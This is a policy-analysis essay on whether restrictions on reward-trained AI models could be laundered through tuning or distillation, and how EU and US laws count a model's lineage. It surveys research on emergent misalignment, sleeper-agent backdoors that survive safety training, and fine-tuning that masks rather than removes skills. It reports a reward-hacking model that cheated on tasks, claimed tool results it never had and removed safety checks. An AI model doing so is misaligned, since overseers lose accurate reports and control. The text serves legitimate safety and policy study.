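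Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced misbehaviour in chat-like tests to zero, but that up to 70% of the original misbehaviour remained in some tests with agent tasks. The safety training was RLHF rather than supervised tuning, so the model isn't quite an example of D. Still, the result fits the idea that training mostly changes behaviour in the situations it covers.

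Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. They then fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The rate was about ten times higher, but still only 0.41%, when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data. The chat examples had therefore removed nearly all of the problem and hidden some of what remained.

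The order of training seems to matter a lot. A model trained on a single mixed dataset of 20% insecure code and 80% chat again looked fine on ordinary questions, but with the Python prompt, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned. Someone who didn't know about the insecure code would have had little reason to try that prompt. A regulator testing D has the same problem, and a description of B's training would at least suggest which prompts to try.

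A model like B is less certain to have broad misbehaviour to hide. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the first part of Anthropic's experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Most of their models learned to cheat, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent, and much of it came from a single test in which the model could frame a colleague. One 7-billion-parameter model did so 71% of the time, while the overall misalignment score of a 120-billion-parameter model fell in the same setting. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that cheated where cheating was fairly easy but did not become misaligned more broadly.

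These results are a good reason not to assume that cheating on tests makes a model malicious. They are less reassuring about D, because a narrow habit of cheating in agent tasks could survive chat training just as a broad one could.

### Looking for the cause inside the model

Behavioural tests can't distinguish a habit that is gone from one that the test failed to trigger. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) therefore examines the internals of a version of GPT-4o made misaligned by training on 6,000 examples of insecure code.

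Correcting the model's behaviour took little training. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, only 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. After the same number of steps on good health advice, which has nothing to do with code, 0.5% were misaligned.

The researchers looked for what had changed using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, about 2.1 million in this case. One feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better, so it is at least part of the cause of the misalignment.

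The toxic persona feature became less active as the model's behaviour improved. In the model corrected with health advice, it stayed above its original level although the bad answers had almost disappeared. Raised activity can matter even when a model seems to behave well. When Wang and colleagues trained other models on mixtures of good and bad data, the feature was already more active at 5% bad data, while the measured rate of misaligned answers was still zero.

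Training on health advice evidently weakened the cause of the misbehaviour without fully removing it. Training on secure code reversed more of the original training, since the model corrected this way was also less likely to keep writing insecure code. Even then, on a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour took much longer than 35 steps to fade, and some had not returned to their normal level after 180 steps.

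This kind of correction is unlikely to delete the toxic persona entirely. GPT-4o learned the feature in pretraining, from unpleasant characters in its training text, and training on the insecure code only made it more active. This may be why so few examples could repair the damage. Habits that B developed over long reinforcement learning might be harder to undo, and Wang and colleagues warn that their result does not show that light tuning can fix every kind of misbehaviour.

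A version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. In other tests, it was more likely than a non-cheating version to claim results from tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its objective. An inspector who used only the standard questions would have found nothing wrong with this model even before anyone tried to correct it.

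### Sleeper agents

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, is the classic evidence that bad behaviour can survive safety training. They trained models to behave harmfully only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then applied reinforcement learning, supervised tuning on good behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalises it. According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, an online post about a later replication, none of the three methods removed the harmful behaviour.

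*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication on Llama models, where the results varied with the details. As in the original paper, supervised tuning on helpful, honest and harmless replies mostly failed to remove the backdoor. Training a 70-billion-parameter model to talk like a pirate did stop it from responding to the trigger, but the harmful behaviour came back when the researchers tried to train away the pirate talk, so the pirate training had evidently only masked it. In one 8-billion-parameter model, neither kind of training removed the backdoor, even when the researchers updated all the weights with unacceptably high learning rates. The paper concludes that results from such artificially trained models need careful checking before anyone generalises from them.

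Later fine-tuning often removes planted behaviour. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter agent. A later round of fine-tuning, chosen without reference to the planted behaviour, erased it in about 56% of cases, and a further round removed most of what was left. However, one model that now behaved normally still had traces of the original trigger in its middle layers. Nobody knows whether such traces make the behaviour easier to bring back.

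Later tuning can remove a behaviour that it does not target, but a developer can't count on this. Researchers planted these behaviours, usually with supervised examples. There is much less evidence about habits that a model developed through reinforcement learning, and the most relevant comes from Anthropic's experiment.

### When tuning damages skills

D's developer will usually want to keep B's skills, and supervised tuning can damage them. *SRFT* (2025) compared both orders of training and found that supervised tuning after reinforcement learning gave consistently disappointing results on reasoning tests. Developers normally do the supervised tuning first.

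*Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that supervised tuning may overwrite what a model learned through reinforcement learning, because in its experiments supervised tuning changed the weights much more in every layer. The changes from reinforcement learning also seem to be more concentrated. Randomly undoing half of the weight changes lowered the reward-trained model's average score on six tests from 35.5% to 29.9%, but lowered the supervised model's score only from 29.3% to 28.4%.

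This conflicts less with the idea of a wrapper than it seems to. A few examples that ask for one change in behaviour may need only a small update, while a large dataset in an unfamiliar style changes the model's predictions for almost every token. Yuan and colleagues measured the size of the updates, but their claim that large updates overwrite earlier skills is still a hypothesis.

A lower score does not prove that a skill is gone. In 2026 experiments, researchers trained Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on another model's answers to everyday chat questions. The students mostly kept their scores on tests of instruction-following and general knowledge, but some became much worse at mathematics, especially at harder problems. Even Qwen models trained on answers from much stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got worse, so imitation of a teacher that was bad at mathematics does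 not fully explain the decline.

The damage was mostly shallow. The researchers trained each student on a few chat answers it had written before the tuning, and this usually restored most of its mathematical ability. General chat could hardly have taught the students that much mathematics, so most of the ability must have survived the tuning. The researchers tentatively suggest that the students had picked up a style of reasoning they were bad at using. In support of this, reasoning models lost less ability when the researchers trained them only on final answers.

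Some losses were harder to reverse. When the researchers updated all the weights, the Qwen models recovered, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not recover fully. Reinforcement learning did not reliably restore performance either.

*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) provides stronger evidence of permanent loss. During supervised tuning, performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems peaked early and then declined, while performance on familiar ones kept improving. Reinforcement learning could then restore much of the lost ability, but not if the supervised tuning had gone on too long. This isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning also failed to restore some of the chat-trained students, even though a few of their own old answers could repair them.

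### Measuring how fast an ability returns

Suppose that D's developer tells a regulator that supervised tuning has removed B's skill at long tasks, and D does indeed score badly on them. The main way to check for masking is the kind of relearning test used in the Korean experiment. The tester briefly trains D and a control, a similar model that never had the skill, on the same examples and counts the steps that each needs to reach a chosen score. If D needs n_D steps and the control needs n₀, then

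speed-up = n₀ / n_D

A speed-up near 1 suggests that the tuning really removed the skill, while a much larger number suggests that the tuning masked it.

In the letter-counting experiment, the control needed about 4,500 steps to learn to count a's. Models that had been able to count a's before fine-tuning needed between 100 and 1,000 steps if their pretraining had included many questions about b's, a speed-up of roughly 4.5 to 45 times. Those that had seen few such questions needed about 3,000 steps, a speed-up of only 1.5 times, so relearning speed does not always show clearly whether fine-tuning hid the ability or removed it.

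Jain and colleagues also ran the test on models that write short children's stories. They taught the models to include plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop, and then trained them to write twists again. The control's pretraining data contained no stories with twists. The table gives the share of stories that a classifier judged to contain a twist. It covers two of the fine-tuned models, both of which began the retraining at the same level as the control.

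| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then tuned to avoid them (higher learning rate) | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Learned twists, then tuned to avoid them (lower learning rate) | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never learned twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Before retraining, all three models appeared equally unable to write twists. The control took 300 steps to reach 44%, while the other two had reached that level by step 30, making them at least ten times as fast. By step 3,000 the control had caught up, so a test at that point alone would have missed the difference. Nearly all the percentages in the experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the researchers judged very few stories at each point. But the training loss showed the same pattern, falling within 30 to 300 steps in the models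 that had previously been able to write twists and never falling as low in the controls.

The test would be harder to apply to D. A good control would be the pretrained model that B started from, since the only difference between them is B's later training, but the developer may have the only copy. An outside tester would also need permission to retrain D, which is much more access than a customer gets.

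A strong control can also hide the effect. If the control needs only a few examples to learn long tasks, as Muennighoff and colleagues' model did to learn long reasoning, the speed-up may be close to 1 even if D has kept everything. One remedy is to retrain on material that doesn't teach the skill, as in the experiments with everyday chat. If D then gets better at 300-step tasks, it can't have learned how from the new examples. If D doesn't improve, it may still have the skill, because this kind of retraining might not bring it out.

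A quick recovery would disprove the developer's claim that the skill was gone, but it wouldn't show how D got the skill. A model that learned to handle long tasks from web text, as E might, could recover just as quickly after similar tuning. The example rule forbids a kind of training rather than a skill, so the regulator would still need evidence of how B was trained.

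## How far current laws look into a model's ancestry

The main AI laws in the EU, California and New York identify powerful models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. Unlike the example rule, they do not restrict what developers may reward a model for, or over how many steps. Whether such a law covers a model like C therefore depends on whether its teacher's computation counts as well as its own.

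### Counting operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce those risks. California and New York draw the line for a "frontier model" at 10^26. For large language models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a standard approximation:

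operations ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. About a third of these operations go into running the model on the text, and the rest into working out how to adjust its weights. A model that only writes text therefore uses about 2 × P × D.

The Commission chose training computation as its measure because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. It concedes that computation is an imperfect proxy for a model's abilities, and computation is an even worse guide to how the model acquired them. If DeepSeek's GPUs were as fast and as busy as those in one of the Commission's worked examples, the largely reinforcement-based training of R1 and its predecessor took about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, a fortieth of the EU threshold. Among models that learned from long-horizon rewards,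 large ones will exceed the threshold because of their size, but smaller ones may not.

### California's definition and its copies

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack, this total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The definition mentions reinforcement learning only as a source of operations to count.

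This definition handles weight ancestors well. If B's developer tunes B to make D, the total for D includes all the computation that went into B, so D is a frontier model if B was. But the definition doesn't mention teachers. C starts from fresh weights, so its count starts at zero, however much went into B.

Most of the duties in *California SB 53* (2025) fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The California Legislature found in the same law that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. A model distilled cheaply from a frontier model fits that description well. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to make an annual assessment, which could recommend a broader definition.

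Other lawmakers have largely copied California. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, closely followed the laws of California and New York and a bill in Illinois. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act), from July 2026, used almost the same definition, again without a clause on distillation. It would let the responsible official raise the computation threshold by regulation, but not lower it. Raising the threshold makes sense if computation gets cheaper and ordinary models begin to exceed it, but it doesn't help with distillation, which lets a developer reach a given level of ability with less computation.

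### New York's distillation clause

New York's first version did cover some students. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, a model could be a frontier model in two ways:

- its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computation
- its developer made it by applying "knowledge distillation" to a model of the first kind, at a computation cost above $5 million.

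The act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The definition would not cover a student as large as its teacher, as in the experiment where Thinking Machines distilled a model into a copy of its own base. A lawyer could also argue that on-policy distillation is not supervised learning, since developers often run it in a reinforcement-learning program. And a very capable student that is still clearly worse than its teacher might not have "similar" capabilities.

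The clause also covered only one generation of students. The teacher had to be a frontier model of the first kind, so a student of C would not be covered even though C was.

A larger gap was that the act's duties fell only on "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computation for training frontier models. B's developer would easily meet that test. A rival that copied B for $10 million would have a frontier model but, if it had no other spending of this kind, would have no duties. The clause therefore applied mainly to copies made in-house by companies that were already training very large models.

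Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The original act would have taken effect after 90 days, on March 19, so its distillation clause was in force for about a week at most. The amending bill, S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), replaces the whole article with a new one that applies from January 1, 2027. The new article uses California's definition of a frontier model, which counts later tuning toward the 10^26 threshold and doesn't mention distillation.

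According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul had complained that the original act placed broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity", and the amendment addressed this by aligning the act with California's law. The distillation clause may have disappeared simply because California had no equivalent. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the new version identifies large developers by revenue rather than by spending on computation. Some guides still describe the old law, including a National Law Review note with a section on the "Knowledge Distillation Provision", which no longer exists.

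The amended act also has a gap for weight ancestors. It appears to treat a person as a frontier developer only if they used more than 10^26 operations on the model themselves. If B's developer releases B's weights and another company tunes them, the result may still be a frontier model, but tuning them probably does not make the second company a frontier developer.

### The European Commission's guidelines

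The EU counts more of a model's ancestry. Under the AI Act, a model's cumulative computation includes computation used for methods meant to improve its abilities before release, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The European Commission interprets this as a general rule that developers should count all computation that contributed to the model's abilities, and explains how the rule applies to particular cases.

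If a developer trains on synthetic data that isn't public, it must count the computation used to generate the data, including data it discarded. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. If the developer starts from existing weights, or merges several sets of weights, it must also count the computation that went into those weights, so D's total includes all of B's.

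But under the guidelines, developers need not count "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation". C's total therefore includes the computation B used to write the examples, but not the computation used to train B. This is hard to reconcile with the general rule, since B's training contributed to C's abilities. The Commission gives no reason for the exception, but there are practical ones. A developer that buys text from someone else's model often can't find out how much computation was used to train it. Counting the teacher's training would also put every student of a very large model over the threshold, including small ones that can do little.

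Oddly, the exception makes the count depend on how developers combine separately trained specialists. If they average the specialists' weights, all the specialists' training counts. If they use on-policy distillation, as DeepSeek did for V4, that training doesn't count unless the student starts from one of the specialists. On-policy distillation is now popular for technical reasons, and it also produces the lower count.

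E inherits nothing from its data ancestors. The guidelines exclude the compute used to generate public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to distinguish that data from other public text. This is sensible for pages collected from the web, but it also seems to let a developer publish B's text, train C on it, and not count the compute used to generate it.

These guidelines date from July 2025 and are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. However, the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The Commission also notes that the list of exclusions may change as technology evolves.

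### Counting the computation behind Model C

Suppose C has 100 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its teacher, B, uses a trillion parameters for each token and took 5 × 10^26 operations to train. B generates 100 billion tokens for C. The developer uses all of them and keeps them private.

| Computation | Operations | EU guidelines | California, and New York from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
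| Training C (6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13) | 9 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| B writing the examples (2 × 10^12 × 10^11) | 2 × 10^23 | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training B | 5 × 10^26 | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Total, including B's writing | | 9.2 × 10^24 | At most 9.2 × 10^24 |
| Threshold | | 10^25 | 10^26 |

C falls below both thresholds. If the computation used to train its teacher, B, were included, the total would be about 5.1 × 10^26, which is above both, and B's training would account for more than 98% of it.

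C's total is only 8% below the EU threshold. If B had written a trillion tokens and the developer had kept the best tenth, B's share would rise to 2 × 10^24 and the total to 1.1 × 10^25, just over the threshold. A developer that filters heavily for success is therefore more likely to exceed the threshold than one that keeps everything. The guidelines also allow an error of 30% in a developer's estimate, so C's developer could report 9.2 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was nearly 1.2 × 10^25.

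New York's original clause depended on cost, so applying it requires a price, assumed here to be $2 an hour to rent a GPU. In one of the Commission's examples, a GPU can do 989 trillion operations per second and runs at half that speed on average, which gives about 1.8 × 10^18 operations per GPU-hour. At that rate, training C takes about 5 million GPU-hours and costs about $10 million, twice the $5 million threshold. B costs about $560 million, so it qualifies as a frontier model of the first kind. Assuming that C's abilities are similar enough to B's, the clause would have covered C at any price above about $1 an hour.

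However, the act counted only the cost of the "final training run". If C's developer trains C on ordinary text and then fine-tunes it separately on B's 100 billion tokens, someone could argue that only the fine-tuning, which costs less than $70,000, is the final run. The phrase more naturally means the whole training of the finished model, as opposed to earlier experiments, but the act didn't settle the point.

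The problem is worse when a developer starts from someone else's open model, as many do. At the same price, the short tuning run by Muennighoff and colleagues would cost about $14, which is below any plausible threshold that counts only the cost of tuning.

### When the EU can go below its threshold

The EU has another way to reach C. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk, regardless of how much computation was used to train it, if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

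Designation avoids the problem of ancestry because it is based on the finished model. That suits C fairly well, since good tests should reveal most of what a student with fresh weights can do. But someone has to notice C and test it first. A developer whose model exceeds a computation threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, while the developer of a model below it does not have to. Designation also depends on C matching the most advanced models, and a student may be well behind them and still be very good at long tasks.

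D is the opposite case. Tests of D are less reliable because supervised tuning may hide some of what it can do, but B's computation counts towards D's total.

That protection is weaker if a different company does the tuning. The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. For a model descended from B, that would be about 1.7 × 10^26 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. Even above that limit, the company has to document only its own changes and new training data, not the model's whole history. This spares thousands of small companies pointless paperwork, but it also means B's original developer may be the only one with full obligations, even if another company's tuning hid what B had learned.

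### What developers have to disclose about ancestors

The EU also requires developers to publish a summary of each general-purpose model's training content. This duty has a much lower threshold, about 10^23 operations, so it would apply to C.

The Commission's template for the summary covers both kinds of ancestor. If the new model is a modified version of an earlier one, the developer names that weight ancestor in a field for model dependencies. The section on synthetic data covers data ancestors, the models that generated text for training. C's developer would therefore have to mention B as a source, even though B's training adds nothing to C's count.

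The answers identify the ancestors but don't explain how their developers trained them. A reader could learn that B generated some of C's training data without learning that B was trained with long-horizon rewards. The reader would need B's own records to find that out. If B is on the market, it has its own public summary, but that summary covers B's training content and not the rewards used to train it.

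The AI Office, which enforces these rules, can also request the technical documentation that developers must keep, which includes the training process, the data and the computation used. The Office could use C's summary to identify B and then request B's documentation, where the description of the training process could well reveal long-horizon rewards. It would be enforcing the AI Act's existing duties, though, as the act does not forbid any kind of reward.

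This chain could break if B never leaves the company. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A teacher that exists only to train other models might fit that exception. But under the Commission's FAQ, a model counts as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service". If C is the product and its developer couldn't have made it without B, one could reasonably argue that B has been placed on the market too.

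American state law deals with internal models more directly but requires less disclosure about ancestors. Under New York's amended act, large frontier developers must manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models and send the state a summary of their assessments, normally every three months. This would apply to B, the hidden teacher, even if nobody outside the company ever used it. When a developer releases a frontier model, it must also publish a report covering matters such as supported languages, intended uses and, for large developers, risk assessments. The report doesn't have to mention the model's ancestors. C, the student that the public uses, isn't a frontier model, so it needs no such report, and the state gets no information about it.

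New York could partly fix this without a new law. The amended act lets the responsible office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could, for example, ask large frontier developers to list the models they have trained on a frontier model's outputs. A company that trains only C still wouldn't be covered, because it isn't a frontier developer.

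### Federal bills in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block models that seem unacceptably dangerous.

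The SAFE draft comes closest to regulating how developers train models. It would let CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI systems, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computation is the most obvious input, but text from a reward-trained teacher is also one, and the tasks and rewards used in reinforcement learning arguably are too. CAISI might therefore be able to impose something like the example rule, and extend it to teachers, without further legislation. This is a generous reading, because it relies on a short phrase in a draft. Most of the bill's measures would also take 18 months to come into effect, according to Hashim and colleagues.

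All three bills would provide for evaluations of advanced models before or after deployment. Like designation in the EU, an evaluation could reveal what C can do, whatever its ancestry. But the evaluators would have to know that C needed evaluating, and a definition copied from California would exclude it.

### Copying without permission

Congress is also considering several measures that explicitly address distillation. They cover who may copy a model but not what the copy has learned, so they would not limit laundering.

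Michelle Lopes Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, defines "adversarial" distillation as the systematic extraction of capabilities from a frontier model to train a competing one. Maldonado supports the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April, but asks for changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. One of Maldonado's main concerns is that foreign companies can benefit from expensive American research without making comparable investments.

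Two later bills have a similar focus. The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in August, addresses foreign adversaries that extract capabilities from American models. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would make it easier for AI companies and security researchers to share information about such attacks, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

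There are good reasons to treat distillation without permission separately from other distillation. Toner told the Senate that developers commonly use distillation to create synthetic training data, and that people largely accept researchers using other companies' models as long as the researchers aren't building commercial competitors. A law against all distillation would disrupt much of the industry.

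Measures against unauthorised copying could still make laundering harder in one situation. If B's developer obeys strict rules and an outsider wants B's abilities without following those rules, blocking the outsider's access keeps the abilities from spreading. But a developer doesn't need permission to copy its own model. Suppose B's developer trains C in-house, and a foreign rival trains an identical model on text obtained through thousands of fake accounts. The measures are aimed at the rival, even though both models' skills come from the same long-horizon rewards.

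## How far back a limit on training objectives would have to reach

A rule aimed at long-horizon rewards would treat the two identical students in the last example alike, regardless of who trained them or who gave permission. But its drafters would have to decide which of a model's ancestors count. Developers could keep the results of forbidden training if the rule covered only a model's last training stage, but a rule that covered every ancestor may forbid nearly every new model.

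### Lineage as a graph

We can draw a model's lineage as a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. The points are models and datasets. An arrow marked "weights" runs from one model to another if the second started from the first one's parameters or absorbed them in a merger. An arrow marked "data" runs from a model to a dataset if the model wrote, scored or selected any of it, and from a dataset to each model that trained on it. Each model also carries a note of the training it received. The running example then looks like this:

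- B → (weights) → D
- B → (data) → saved trajectories → (data) → C
- models like B → (data) → public web text → (data) → E

When a model trains on its own successes, each round produces a new version. Each version is a separate point in the graph, so the arrows never form a loop.

Let R be the set of models that received outcome rewards on tasks of more than 100 steps. An extended version of the example rule would forbid every model in R and every model reachable from R by following arrows. How much it forbids depends on which arrows count. A path can include both weights arrows and data arrows. For example, if a developer trains a fresh model on D's output, the path from B to that model is a weights arrow followed by two data arrows.

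### Four possible scopes

A last-stage rule depends only on how a model's final stage of training worked, so it follows no arrows. A weights rule follows weights arrows. A deliberate-data rule also follows data arrows, but only where a developer knowingly used a model to produce training data. An all-text rule follows every arrow, including those that pass through public text.

| Rule | C | D | E | What it misses | What it forbids needlessly |
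|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-stage | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Every kind of laundering | Very little |
| Weights | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Copies made from fresh weights | Models that really have lost what B learned |
| Deliberate-data | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Text from B that reaches a developer through the open web | Weak students, and models that used B only for chores such as rewording |
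| All-text | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Little on paper, but nobody could enforce it | Almost every new general-purpose model |

The last-stage rule is weak because B's own developer could satisfy it by adding a short supervised stage at the end, which is all that D is. The rule also depends on training being divided into stages. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, an entirely synthetic body of text designed to cover all of a model's training in a single stage. An inspector would find no rewards in that stage, no matter which models wrote the text.

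The weights rule is the easiest extension to justify, because D's own network went through B's forbidden training at an earlier stage. The rule would sometimes forbid a model whose developer had removed B's skills, but such removal is hard to prove. Its main weakness is that it would encourage developers to distill B into C instead, and Thinking Machines' quick distillation of a reward-trained model suggests that this would take little extra work.

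The deliberate-data rule closes that route. It also applies to pretraining, where developers now use large amounts of synthetic text. The training data for the open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, and nearly 17% of the training text consists of problem-solving trajectories with explicit reasoning. For the models in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens, largely by having models reword web documents. The rule would require both developers to know how the models that wrote this text had been trained.

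The rule probably shouldn't treat reworded text the same as text in which the teacher makes decisions, such as reasoning and trajectories. A model that rewords an encyclopedia article passes on much less of its skill at long tasks than one that writes out its attempts to fix a bug. A narrower version of the rule could therefore cover only the second kind of text. But research on subliminal learning has shown that traits can pass through even lists of numbers, mainly between models with the same starting weights. The narrower version would be safer if it still covered rewording whenever the teacher and student share a base model.

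"Deliberately" also needs a definition. The term clearly covers a developer who samples from B, but not one who crawls the web and happens to pick up B's text. A developer who downloads a public dataset whose documentation names B as its source falls between these cases, but should count as acting deliberately because they know as much about the text's origin as if they had generated it. Publishing B's output in order to collect it again should also count.

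### The case for following ancestry

The example rule is meant to keep long-horizon rewards from shaping powerful models. If a student can acquire the same skills by copying, it makes little sense to forbid the teacher and allow the student. Copying takes little compute once a teacher exists, as DeepSeek's students showed, and a rule covering only the last stage of training would hardly affect developers that already finish their main models by distilling reward-trained specialists. The evidence that students also acquire a teacher's goals is much weaker, but a regulator worried only about skills already has enough reason to examine how a model's ancestors were trained.

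Enforcement is another reason for the limit to cover C. B may never leave the company that trained it, so an inspector may only see C. If C's developer has to account for the text C was trained on, someone will ask what produced it. And if C is illegal because B was, the developer no longer benefits from hiding B.

American regulators have followed a similar logic with data. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the remedy of "algorithmic disgorgement", the forced deletion of algorithms built on illegally collected data, to the Federal Trade Commission's case against Cambridge Analytica in 2019. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then a commissioner, argued that a company should not profit from such data or from any algorithm it developed with that data. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app called Ever, shows how far this can reach. The company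 had to delete three things:

- the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts
- "face embeddings", the lists of numbers it had computed from users' faces without their express consent
- any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from the app's users.

Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models and had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order set no minimum share, so it covered even a model trained only slightly on users' faces. An order against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo also required the deletion of models built on children's data, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022).

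This is a good precedent for the principle that a product can be unlawful because of what went into it, but a weaker one for following that principle through several generations of models. Suppose that Everalbum had used its face-recognition model to label a set of lawfully obtained photos and trained a new model on the labels. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the company had developed the new model "in part" using its users' faces. The orders also punish one company for a specific wrong after an investigation, whereas a lineage rule would bind every developer in advance.

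Such a remedy can come late. Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, received about three million photos from the dating site OkCupid in 2014, in breach of OkCupid's own privacy policy. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the company deleted the photos and the models trained on them only in 2026. In those twelve years, the models could have been used to produce many others. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and its settlement with OkCupid did not require anyone to delete anything. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai confirmed to Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had deleted the models. Trahan thought the FTC should have insisted on deletion.

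The FTC seems to be growing less willing to order deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that, on the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador called the deletion of data and algorithms "the more extreme measures". He did not rule out any option but wanted remedies that solve the problem. If deletion looks extreme for a face-recognition model, a regulator will find it much harder to order for a model that millions of people use every day.

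### Public text and minimum thresholds

The strongest objection to following data is that there may be no clean text left. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that AI developers often train on. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. At 24%, a random sample of 20 pages would contain at least one such page more than 99% of the time.

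The share of AI-written pages was 11.6% on the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least connected, which mostly belong to small businesses, local groups and individuals. It was also lower on government and university sites. By favouring well-known sites, a developer could therefore reduce the contamination but not eliminate it. The only nearly clean option is text collected before 2022, and a model trained only on that text would have no information about the years since.

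These figures overstate the problem for the example rule in one respect. They count every page with any AI text, even one that a person wrote and a chatbot polished, and they don't show which model was involved. Most of the AI text presumably came from chat assistants doing short tasks rather than from models with long-horizon training, but a developer can't separate the two. Visokay and colleagues could correct for their detectors' mistakes across millions of pages, but deciding whether B wrote a particular page is much harder. An all-text rule would therefore either forbid E and everything like it, or depend on facts that nobody can establish.

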